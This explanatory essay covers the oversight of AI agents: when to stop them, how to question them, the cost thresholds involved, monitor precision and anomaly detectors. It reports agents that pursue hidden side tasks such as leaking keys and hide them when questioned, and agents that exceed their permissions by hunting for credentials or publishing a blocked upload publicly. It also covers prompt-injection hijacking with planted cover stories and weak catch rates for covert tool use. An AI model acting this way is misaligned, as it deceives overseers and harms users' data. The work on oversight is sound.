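# When an overseer should stop an AI agent and demand a justification

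## What does it mean to stop an AI agent and ask for its reasons?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. It works in a loop of planning, acting and reacting to results, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, illustrates this loop with a claim for travel expenses. The agent reads photographs of the receipts, plans the steps and submits each item to the employer's system. If the system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding a nightly cap, the agent might ask the user whether it may look up the expenses policy before it tries again.

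A *tool call* is a single action the agent takes outside its own text, such as a shell command, a web request or an expense item. The *trajectory* is the full sequence of inputs, reasoning and actions on one task. The *overseer* is the person or software with the authority to question, pause or stop the agent. Many overseers rely on a *monitor*, a program or second AI model that reads what the agent does and reports anything suspicious.

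Suppose a company's coding agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. One might delete a branch of code that a colleague still needs, and another might copy a password to a public page. Nobody knows in advance which 10 calls will be harmful. If a reviewer spent thirty seconds on every call, checking one day's calls would take 83 hours. That is a full day's work for more than ten people, and the company acquired the agent to save that sort of labour.

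Thirty seconds may also be optimistic. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. In practice, people check less as the work gets harder. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. It suggests this is partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

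Overseers therefore have to choose when to stop an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and recommends human decisions at defined points instead. Products have also moved away from asking people to approve each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that a classifier would screen these actions instead on most non-enterprise plans, partly because users were approving 97% of requests, a sign of approval fatigue (attention that declines as requests pile up).

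A *trigger* is a condition that makes the overseer stop the agent or ask it a question. A *justification* is the reasons and evidence that the agent gives in reply.

### What an overseer can do

The mildest response is to log the action and let the agent carry on. This takes almost no effort at the time, but it prevents nothing, and the log is useful only if somebody reads it later. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a control system for businesses such as insurers. The system lets an agent proceed under observation alone only if the company could reverse the action or make good the damage.

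The overseer can also question an agent while it keeps working. Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interactive Monitoring* with five agents on ten tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. In some runs, they also gave the agent a harmful side task, such as leaking an internal key while emailing meeting agendas. A monitor model could question the agent but not block its actions, and each question came after the action that prompted it, so questioning could not undo a leak. It did change what agents did later. Agents that expected live oversight but were not questioned completed the side task in 46.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% when the monitor questioned them freely and 29.3% when it questioned them more selectively.

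Questioning also interfered with honest work. Under free questioning, the monitor interrogated the agent in 87.3% of the runs that had no side task, and success at the legitimate work in those runs fell by an estimated 8.8 percentage points. Selective questioning reduced success by less, between 0 and 3.3 points depending on the monitor.

A pause stops the agent until an answer arrives, and what it can prevent depends on its timing. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) places the decisive moment at the *commit*, when a tool call crosses the boundary of the agent's system and starts to have effects outside it. Until then, an overseer can stop the action and has nothing to undo, but afterwards the overseer can only try to repair the effects. If the action is irreversible, repair may be impossible, and asking about it at that point is what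 *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls notification rather than control. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic used Claude to classify about a million tool calls and judged 0.8% of them irreversible, typically emails to customers. At that rate, the company in the example would see 80 a day.

Pausing an agent delays its work. Another model may judge the agent's answer in seconds, but if the question goes to a person, which is called *escalation*, the agent may wait until morning.

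Blocking refuses one tool call and leaves the agent free to try another way. Claude Code returns the refusal and the reason to the agent, so a mistaken block usually means a single retry, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the call, and the user could decide what to do next.

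A blocked agent may reach the same result by a different route, so Claude Code hands the decision to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for making agents follow set procedures, has blocks of varying strictness. One kind becomes a full stop after a certain number of attempts. Another is closer to a request to think again, because it gives way if the agent's very next call is an exact repeat, which the software treats as a deliberate override.

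Ending the session prevents all further actions, but it also abandons any unfinished legitimate work. In the runs with a side task, Shan and colleagues found that a monitor with the power to end the run reduced performance on the legitimate task by 13.5 points more than free questioning did. It also cut completion of the side task by a further 8 points, but the confidence interval on that figure includes zero. Nobody was available to review a stop and restart the agent, so the comparison probably overstates how much legitimate work would be lost in an office with someone on duty. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks may be ineffective where an agent takes irreversible actions.

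These five responses are ordered from least to most control over the agent. They are not always in order of delay, since a block that leads to one retry holds up the work far less than a pause that lasts all night.

### Before, during and after

A check *before* an action examines a tool call that the agent has proposed but not yet made, or a whole plan before work begins. Only this kind of check can prevent the first harm, but circumstances can change between approval and action. Bhadane and colleagues describe an agent that may approve insurance payouts below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800, but before the money leaves, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200, so the approval is no longer valid. They propose a second check at the moment of payment. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, their system found 15 approvals that had gone out of date, held 14 of the actions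 in time and had to compensate for the other. Bhadane and colleagues chose the rules and the order of events, and some of them work for a vendor, so the replay shows how the logic works but is weak evidence of how the system would perform in a real firm.

Checking during a task means reviewing the agent's actions as they happen, while some harm can still be prevented. This can catch combinations of tool calls that look harmless individually, such as reading a confidential document and then writing to an outsider. People seem to do little of this kind of checking. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) seldom watched their coding agents in real time, and did much of their oversight before the agent started, by setting limits and revising plans with it.

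A check *after* the task cannot prevent harm that has already happened, but it can lead to repairs and better rules. Reviewers find more if they also examine how the agent reached its result. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies. Its numbers fell within the permitted tolerance, and the researchers didn't discover until they reviewed its method that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed.

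Companies can use different checks for different levels of risk. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a guide from Singapore's digital regulator, describes how the software firm Dayos does this for internal IT requests. The agent handles password resets and similar reversible jobs (60% of requests) by itself, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the fix before the agent carries it out. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

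### Why an agent might do something dangerous

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons:

- *Overeagerness.* The agent pursues the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. It hits a login error, for example, and starts searching the system for other credentials that might work.
- *Honest mistake.* The agent acts on a false assumption about what an action will affect, and deletes a shared resource that it took for a test copy.
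- *Hijacking.* Somebody has planted instructions in a file, web page or tool result, and the agent follows them in place of the user's. The usual name for this is *prompt injection*.
- *A goal of its own.* The agent works towards something that neither the user nor an attacker asked for. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for it.

Asking the agent for its reasons is most promising in the first two cases, where the agent has no reason to hide what it is doing. An overeager agent can say which instruction it was following, such as "clean up old branches", and the overseer can then see that the instruction never covered deleting the team's shared copies. The overseer needs to compare the instruction with the action, and not just read the answer, because an agent can produce persuasive rationalisations, such as a claim that the user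 had implicitly approved the action earlier. Anthropic keeps the agent's own prose away from its classifier for this reason.

When an agent has made an honest mistake, the wording of the overseer's question matters a lot. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user told an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. If asked "Is this the right job?", the agent would probably have said yes, but if asked "How do you know?", it could only have cited the similar name.

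A hijacked agent might name the planted text as its source, which would confirm the hijacking. But an attacker can plant a cover story along with the order, so the overseer should check what the agent has read as well as its answer.

An agent with a goal of its own is the hardest case. Shan and colleagues found that 28–31% of first answers disclosed the side task under their standard instructions, but only 2–4% did when they told the agent to keep it private. Those agents had received their goals in a prompt, so the figures may not carry over to a goal that arose in training. Questioning the secretive agents still reduced completion of the side task by 18 points, so an overseer can apparently change what an agent does without learning its goal.

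### Triggers, ways of watching, and their errors

The overseer can't see these causes directly and has to rely on signs. Some triggers come from the agent's inputs, such as a web page that contains orders. Others come from its actions, such as a single drastic command or a series of steps that look wrong together. Others come from its incentives, when misleading the overseer would help the agent do better at its task or at some other goal.

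An overseer can also watch an agent in three main ways. *Random audits* review a random sample of actions. *Anomaly detection* flags activity that differs enough from past normal activity. A *monitor model* checks whether the agent's actions look harmful.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a monitor can err by raising an alarm over something harmless or by missing something harmful. Suppose the company's monitor flags 8 of the day's 10 harmful calls and 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones.

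| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all actions that are harmful, before any check | 10 of 10,000 = 0.1% |
| False alarm rate | Share of harmless actions that the monitor flags | 100 of 9,990 = 1% |
| Miss rate | Share of harmful actions that the monitor fails to flag | 2 of 10 = 20% |
| Precision | Share of flagged actions that are in fact harmful | 8 of 108 = 7% |

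More than nine in ten of the monitor's alarms are false, even though it wrongly flags only 1% of harmless calls, because harmful calls are so rare. If 100 of the 10,000 calls were harmful and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, it would catch 80 of them and raise 99 false alarms, and its precision would rise to 45%.

When Anthropic tested its own classifier, a fast first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. At those rates, the company would get about 850 false alarms and 9 real catches a day. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. With both stages running, the false alarm rate fell to 0.4% but the miss rate rose to 17%, which would give the company 40 false alarms and 8 catches a day. The miss rates are shaky because they rest on 52 harmful actions. Whether 8 catches justify 40 needless interruptions depends on how disruptive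 each interruption is and how much damage each harmful call would have done.

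## How likely must trouble be before stopping is worth the cost?

Forty false alarms and 8 catches make 48 interruptions. If the reviewer recognises all 8 harmful calls, that is six interruptions for each one prevented, so the interruptions are worth it if a harmful call does more than six times as much damage as an interruption.

The same comparison works for a single tool call. Let *p* be the probability that the call is harmful, *L* the loss if a harmful call goes ahead, and *c* the cost of stopping the agent to check. Letting the call run costs *p* × *L* on average. Stopping costs *c* whether or not anything was wrong, and for now suppose that the reviewer always gets it right. Stopping is then cheaper when *pL* > *c*, which means when

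*p* > *c*/*L*.

Suppose a stop takes five minutes of an engineer's time and a harmful call loses about a week of work, or roughly 500 times as much. A stop is then worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 1/500, or 0.2%. The engineer should look at a call even if it is 99.7% likely to be fine.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, express the same threshold as a probability of being right. An agent should hand a decision to a human when that probability is below 1 − *c*/*L*, which is 99.8% at the costs above. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that a constant bias in the agent's estimate of its own accuracy raises the expected cost, because it shifts the threshold the agent actually uses. If the right threshold is 75% and the agent overrates its accuracy by 10 points, it will hand over only decisions where its true accuracy is below 65%.

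The rule is much older than AI agents. Yu, Liu and Zhang treat it as a standard result in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) and apply it to a model that predicts whether a river will be too warm for salmon. In their example, a missed warm day costs 100 units, a false alarm costs 3 and an expert review costs 1. When the model predicts a safe day, the expert should check if the chance of error is above 1%. When it predicts a warm day, the expert should check only if that chance is above 33%, because a false alarm costs much less than a missed warm day. A single confidence threshold for everything an agent does would ignore this difference.

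### When the reviewer misses things

Now suppose the reviewer catches only a share *q* of the harmful calls they look at. Stopping costs *c* plus the harm that slips through, (1 − *q*)*pL*. This is less than *pL* when

*p* > *c*/(*qL*).

If reviewers catch one harmful call in five, the threshold in the company's case rises from 0.2% to 1%. Each stop still costs the same but prevents a fifth as much harm, so fewer stops are worth making. If *c* is greater than *qL*, no stop is worth making, and the company would do better to spend the money on improving the review.

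Reviewers can also introduce errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a more general rule: review is worthwhile if the probability of error exceeds *r* + *c*/*L*, where *r* is the probability of error that remains after review. If the reviewer can only veto the agent's proposal, *r* is (1 − *q*)*p* and the formula reduces to the one above. If the reviewer does the task again from scratch, *r* is the reviewer's own error rate, so review is not worthwhile when the agent is already better at the task. Yu and colleagues calculated that an expert would have to be right about 93% of the time to improve on their model in the cases it sent for review. In their simulations, the threshold fell between 90% and 95%.

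### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose the company installs a detector that catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On the day's 10,000 calls, it raises 9 true flags and about 500 false ones, so about 1.8% of its flags are correct.

Stopping on every flag can still be worthwhile. The average call has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, below the 0.2% threshold, so stopping calls at random would waste money. A flagged call has a 1.8% chance, nine times the threshold.

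| Which calls the company stops | Cost of the stops | Harm prevented by a perfect reviewer | Harm prevented if *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The 509 flagged calls | 509 | 4,500 | 900 |
| All 10,000 calls | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

With the weaker reviewer, the margin is thin. If the agent made 5 harmful calls a day instead of 10, precision would fall to 0.9%, just under the 1% threshold, and the company would lose money by stopping on flags. The 1.8% is also an average across flags, some of which will be much stronger than others. If the detector gives a score, the company should apply the threshold to each score separately and ignore the weakest flags.

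Published accuracy figures can make a detector seem more precise than it will be in use. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They then tested their own detector, which did well on the usual measure, ranking a hijacked session as more suspicious than an innocent one 88% of the time. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the mix of innocent sessions moved the precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. By the cost rule, an alert with a precision of 7.6% is worth a perfect reviewer's time if an attack costs more than about 13 reviews, which an attack on an agent with access to a payment system could easily do. Their detector examined only finished sessions, though,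 so a review could limit the damage but not prevent it.

An older paper, Axelsson's (1999) *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, is more pessimistic. It uses the example of a hypothetical small computer network with a million log records and two break-ins a day. A detector that caught both break-ins but also raised 100 false alarms would have a precision of about 2%, almost exactly the same as in the company's case. Axelsson thought that nobody would pay attention to its alarms at that point.

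Axelsson's guess about human behaviour fits into the formula, because a reviewer who has stopped paying attention has a low *q*. With 509 flags a day, the company breaks even at a *q* of about 11%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers whose reliability falls as requests accumulate, so the best threshold depends on how many requests they have already had. If an overseer sets the threshold assuming *q* is fixed, the extra stops may lower *q*.

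How disruptive a stop is also depends on how much of the agent's work it halts. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a detector with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% per call. If each flag sends only that call to a reviewer, false alarms give the reviewer 5% of calls to check. If each flag halts the whole agent, the detector would halt 59% of tasks, because a task contains many calls and a flag on any of them halts it. Halting an agent therefore needs a stricter threshold than reviewing a call, and the overseer has to set that threshold by the share of tasks it would halt.

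### When can an answer change the decision?

So far a stop has meant that a reviewer examines the call and finds out, with some reliability, whether it is harmful. If the overseer instead asks the agent for its reasons, the benefit depends on how the overseer uses the answer. Decision theorists call this benefit the *value of information*, which is the expected result of deciding after the answer minus the expected result of deciding now. It is zero if the best action is the same after every possible answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to agents that put questions to their users. Their agent works out the best action after each possible answer, averages the expected results, and subtracts the value of acting immediately and a penalty for asking. It asks the question only if the total is positive.

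Suppose that blocking a harmless call among the same 509 flagged calls wastes 20 units of work. Blocking all 509 would prevent 4,500 units of harm but waste 10,000 units of work, so an overseer who can't ask anything should let them run. Now suppose the overseer can ask "Are you sure?", which takes 1 unit of work each time, and the agent says yes for 97% of the harmless calls and 95% of the harmful ones. On average, the agent would say no for 15 harmless calls and 0.45 harmful ones. Blocking those would waste 300 units of work to prevent 225 units of harm, so the overseer should let every call run whatever the agent replies, and the 509 units of work used to ask are wasted.

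A better question is "Which instruction told you to do this?" Suppose the agent can't point to a genuine instruction for 5% of the harmless calls and 60% of the harmful ones. Blocking those calls wastes 500 units and saves 2,700. After paying for the questions, the company is about 1,700 units ahead. These percentages are invented, and real ones would depend on the agent, but the comparison shows why a question that nearly every agent answers the same way isn't worth asking.

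Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to order a test. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* says that a test is useful only if its result is likely to affect the patient's treatment, and dates the threshold model behind this idea to 1975. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer, who introduced that model, later added two thresholds for cases where an imperfect test is available. The doctor should rule out the disease without testing if its probability is below the lower threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one. For the question about instructions, the two thresholds are about 0.7% and 8%, using the company's numbers. The overseer should let a call run if the chance of harm is below 0.7%, ask if it is between the two, and block without asking if it is above 8%. An overseer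 who always asks before blocking will therefore waste some questions on calls that are already suspicious enough to block.

Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, such as a fixed confidence threshold, in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking. But in those tasks the agent asked questions to learn what an honest user wanted. An overseer who questions a suspicious agent can't assume the answers are honest, so asking is less useful, and these tests don't measure how much less.

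### Harm that nobody can undo, and the cost of waiting

If a mistake is easy to fix, *L* is just the time it takes to fix it. Deleting a branch of code might take ten minutes to undo if there is a backup and weeks if there isn't. At *c* = 1 unit, or five minutes, the threshold with a backup would be 50%. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that considers how easily a mistake can be fixed when deciding whether to question its user. When simulated users could easily correct it after it had acted, the assistant often concluded that asking first would add nothing.

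Irreversible actions need more care than a large *L* alone suggests. *Metis AI* (2026) summarises a 1974 argument by the economists Arrow and Fisher that when an action is irreversible and its results are uncertain, keeping the choice open while new information arrives has extra value. They called this *quasi-option value*. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) draws the usual conclusion for investment, that a firm should generally want more than a positive expected return before committing money it can't get back.

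Suppose an agent is about to email a new price list to every customer. Sending it now gains 10 units if the prices are right and loses 500 if they are wrong, and there is a 1% chance that they are wrong. The expected value of sending now is 9.9 − 5 = 4.9. The finance team will confirm the prices in an hour, and waiting for them loses 2 units. If the agent waits and sends the email only if the prices are right, the expected value rises to 9.9 − 2 = 7.9. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) splits the value of waiting into the gain from adapting to what one learns, which is 5 here, and the loss from delay, which is 2. If nobody were going to check the prices, waiting would still lose 2 units but gain nothing.

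However, treating every irreversible action as a disaster would be a mistake. Nobody can recall routine emails once they are sent, but most do little harm even when they contain an error. An overseer who sets *L* at infinity for anything irreversible has to stop the agent whenever the probability of error is above zero.

Waiting often makes up most of *c*. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, separate the costs of interrupting a person, of the time that person takes to answer, and of the task standing still. If a pause that costs 1 unit in the afternoon costs 30 units overnight, the company's threshold rises from 0.2% to 6%. The cost is lower if the agent has other work to do in the meantime. In one of their examples, a purchasing agent needs to know the longest acceptable delivery time, but can collect suppliers' prices while it waits for the manager to answer. Wang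 and colleagues show that such an agent can do better by asking earlier. An overseer can keep the cost down by holding back only the doubtful action and letting the agent continue with the rest.

When several agents share one reviewer, each question also delays the answers to all the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no method that scores each task separately can always find the best order. Their method estimates how much pairs of tasks delay each other, and on 864 synthetic cases it reduced total cost by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules. *Queue & AI* (2026) similarly finds that checking an AI draft is worthwhile only if the chance of error exceeds a threshold that includes the extra waiting the check causes for everything else in the queue. The right value of *c* is therefore higher when the reviewer is busier.

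The overseer may also be able to let the agent take another harmless step and look again. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, simulated an agent that could hand its task to a stronger model at any point. A rule that compared handing over now with never handing over handed over 68% of tasks and got 93.4% of final answers right. A rule that allowed for the evidence still to come handed over 40% and got 96.0% right. Shaikh designed the simulation so that each step gave useful evidence, but a real agent's steps may provide much less. Either way, the overseer can safely keep watching only until the agent proposes something it can't undo.

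### Can the agent apply the rule itself?

Estimating *p* is difficult when the threshold is very low. Yu and colleagues trained a separate model to predict when their river model would be wrong. It ranked the errors slightly better than the river model's own confidence did, but its losses were higher (0.567 review units a day against 0.416) because it sent too many days to the expert. It had only 1,195 training examples from which to learn to recognise a 1% risk. If a company's threshold were 0.2%, a sample of 1,000 calls exactly at that threshold would contain only 2 harmful ones on average.

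The agent seems a natural choice to decide when to ask, since it has seen more of the task than anyone. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this with eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The models had to predict recorded human decisions or preferences: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. A fifth set of questions, about moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a side check. Each model first made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a human. The prompt usually included a hint with a stated accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans.

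DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the accuracy of the hint to estimate the accuracy at which each model would pass on half of its decisions, which they call the model's *implicit threshold*. The last column below shows how many times as bad as a review an error would have to be, under the cost rule, for each threshold to be right.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
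| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would pass on most decisions even if the hint were always right. Model size did not predict caution. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was far less cautious than GPT-5-nano. The prompts in this part of the experiment included no information about costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that switched models could get a very different number of requests without changing any settings. Newer models have replaced most of these, and their thresholds may differ.

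DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated each model's confidence in its own accuracy by removing the hint and measuring how often the model still passed its decisions on. If a model passed on as many as it did with a 90% hint, they took its estimate of its own accuracy to be 90%. By this indirect measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with a self-estimate of 80% and an accuracy of 78%, but its averages hid errors in both directions. It underrated itself by up to 38 points on some loan decisions and overrated itself by up to 27 on some toxic comments.

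Telling the models how much worse a wrong answer was than passing the decision on helped some of them. When the prompt said it was four times as bad, the right threshold was 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62.0% of the time without this ratio, 63.9% with it, and 61.9% when it reasoned at length without it. With both the ratio and longer reasoning, it made the right choice 78.8% of the time. GPT-5-mini improved from 64.7% to 75.8% with the ratio alone, and to 87.1% when it also reasoned for longer.

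Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, worked best. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that read the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with the cost of asking. The model then made almost no mistakes at cost ratios from 2 to 50, even on the film task, which they had left out of training. Without the hint, its score fell to about 84%. Its arithmetic was still correct, but the training had not taught it how often it was right, so it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 4, where the exact figure matters most, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

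Real tasks rarely come with a reliable hint. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), agents passed 75% to 89% of tasks when they had all the information they needed, but 4% to 24% when some was missing and they had to decide whether to ask for it. Training improved this too, and the gains carried over to other kinds of task. Overconfidence is still the hardest fault to correct from outside, because an agent that is confident but wrong doesn't ask for help. When Shaikh made such cases 30% of the tasks the agent would get wrong in the simulation, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the agent asked for help less often.

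An overseer should therefore welcome an agent's requests but not rely on them. The overseer can measure how often the agent is right at each kind of action, set *c* and *L* without the agent's help, and give the agent these figures. Even then, the agent's silence is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and no evidence at all if the agent is hijacked or has something to hide.

Low confidence should not be the only reason for an agent to request human review. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a medical system in which AI agents with roles such as nurse, physician and specialist review a case at up to three levels. Each agent rates the risk, states its confidence and recommends whether the case should go higher. The agents tended to be more confident in cases the system sent for human review than in those it handled alone, and when confidence was above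 about 90%, they had mostly rated the risk as high or critical. The cost rule can produce the same pattern. Suppose a review costs 1 unit. An agent that is 95% sure of an action should ask for review if a mistake would cost 500 units, because its expected loss is 25 units. An agent that is only 60% sure should go ahead if a mistake would cost 2 units, because its expected loss is 0.8.

The finding is less surprising than Kim and colleagues suggest. The confidence score measured how sure an agent was of its risk rating, so a high score could mean the agent was certain the case was dangerous. Kim and colleagues also instructed the agents to escalate high-risk cases. In a study with six doctors and 20 triage cases, the doctors' feedback raised the system's correct answers from 8 to 12 without making any right answers wrong. The doctors agreed only moderately on how necessary human review was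 in each case.

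## Which inputs should make an overseer suspicious?

An overseer who can't rely on the agent to ask for help has to look for other signs of trouble. The earliest signs are in what the agent reads: the user's request, files, web pages and the results of its tool calls.

An input may be unlike anything in the agent's training or testing, such as a program in a language the company has never used. It may carry instructions from someone other than the user, such as a web page that tells any visiting agent to send it files. Or it may contradict something the agent or the overseer assumed. If everyone assumes the agent is working in a sealed test system, a reply from a real company's server shows they are wrong.

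Statistical detectors can find unfamiliar inputs, but they are much less useful against planted instructions, which can look ordinary, and false assumptions, which may never have been written down.

### Measuring how unusual an input is

A detector first turns the input into a *vector*, a list of numbers. Language models already represent each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, often with thousands of numbers. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a safety filter for software built on language models, averages the token vectors from the model's second-to-last layer, so long and short inputs produce vectors of the same length.

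The next step is to measure how far the vector is from those of past normal inputs. A common choice is the *Mahalanobis distance*:

*d*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)].

Here *x* is the new vector, *μ* is the average of the normal vectors, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. In the simple version described in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), *μ* is a single average of safe inputs. *AdaptiveGuard* calculates one distance to an average safe input and another to an average unsafe input, then uses the smaller distance, so it flags only inputs that resemble neither.

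Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations that are rare among normal inputs. This matters because the clearest signs of misbehaviour may be in numbers that hardly vary for normal inputs, as *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports.

Suppose a detector described web pages by only two numbers, their paragraphs and their links. The pages that the company's agent normally reads average 50 paragraphs and 20 links, with standard deviations of 10 and 2. Longer pages tend to have more links, with a correlation of 0.8. The agent now opens two pages of 70 paragraphs, one with 24 links and the other with 16. Both are the same straight-line distance from the average. With two numbers, the Mahalanobis formula becomes

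*d*² = (*a*² + *b*² − 2*rab*) / (1 − *r*²),

where *a* and *b* are the two deviations, measured in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation. For the page with 24 links, *a* and *b* are both 2, so *d*² = (4 + 4 − 6.4)/0.36 = 4.4 and *d* = 2.1. For the page with 16 links, *b* is −2, so *d*² = (4 + 4 + 6.4)/0.36 = 40 and *d* = 6.3. The page with 16 links is three times as far away because long pages normally have many links and this one has few.

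The overseer then needs a cut-off. They can measure the distances of 1,000 normal pages that they left out when calculating the average and the covariances, and choose a cut-off that only 10 of those pages exceed. About 1% of similar normal pages will then raise false alarms. If the cut-off is 3.0, the page with 24 links passes and the page with 16 raises an alarm.

*From Actions to Understanding* (2026) describes a formal version of this method, *conformal anomaly detection*, which provably keeps the probability of a false alarm below a level the overseer chooses. The guarantee applies only to new inputs from the same source as the held-out ones. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses a similar method on robots and warns that it isn't guaranteed to catch failures or to avoid false alarms when a robot succeeds in an unfamiliar situation.

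Establishing a low false alarm rate also takes a lot of normal data. Suppose the overseer sets the cut-off at the largest distance among *m* normal cases. The true false alarm rate exceeds 5% only if all *m* cases fall in the lowest 95% of normal distances, which has probability 0.95ᵐ. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses this reasoning to show that 95% confidence in a 5% false alarm rate requires at least 59 independent normal cases. By the same reasoning, a 1% rate requires 299. Fifty-nine tool results from one task would not be enough, because they aren't independent.

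### How well do these detectors work?

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained a safety classifier on a deliberately narrow set of conversations. They tested it on seven kinds of failure kept out of the training data, including extreme flattery, scheming and lies about tool calls. With the cut-off set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of familiar harmless conversations, the classifier caught 39% of the failures on average. Adding the Mahalanobis distance to its score raised this to 45%.

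If a detector did as well on the company's 10,000 daily calls, a flagged call would have about a 4% chance of being harmful, some 20 times the 0.2% threshold. But that estimate is based on an average, and detection rates varied widely. The combined detector caught 65% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training, compared with 46% for the classifier alone. An agent's overseer would most want to catch an assistant secretly using tools, for instance to send a user's data to outsiders, but the combined detector caught only 8.5% of these cases, compared with 3% for the classifier alone.

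Gao tested a detector on an agent that had just read a planted instruction. The detector used the agent's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it works) to predict whether the agent would carry the instruction out. It ranked a harmful attempt above a harmless one 92% of the time, but with the cut-off set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once in ten attempts. Gao treats this result as provisional, having set a minimum of 40 harmful cases in advance. Cut-offs meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20%, so the normal cases used to set them were apparently a poor guide to the test cases. Similar detectors did better elsewhere, including one for high-stakes requests that caught 64% at the 5% cut-off. An overseer should therefore ask for the catch rate at the cut-off they intend to use, because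 a good ranking score doesn't guarantee a good catch rate.

### Unusual inputs are often harmless

Feng and colleagues also translated harmless conversations into Swahili to test the detectors on unfamiliar but safe inputs. The classifier with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of them. The same thing might happen when a company starts a project in a new programming language. Nearly every input would raise an alarm, so the overseer would learn almost nothing from one.

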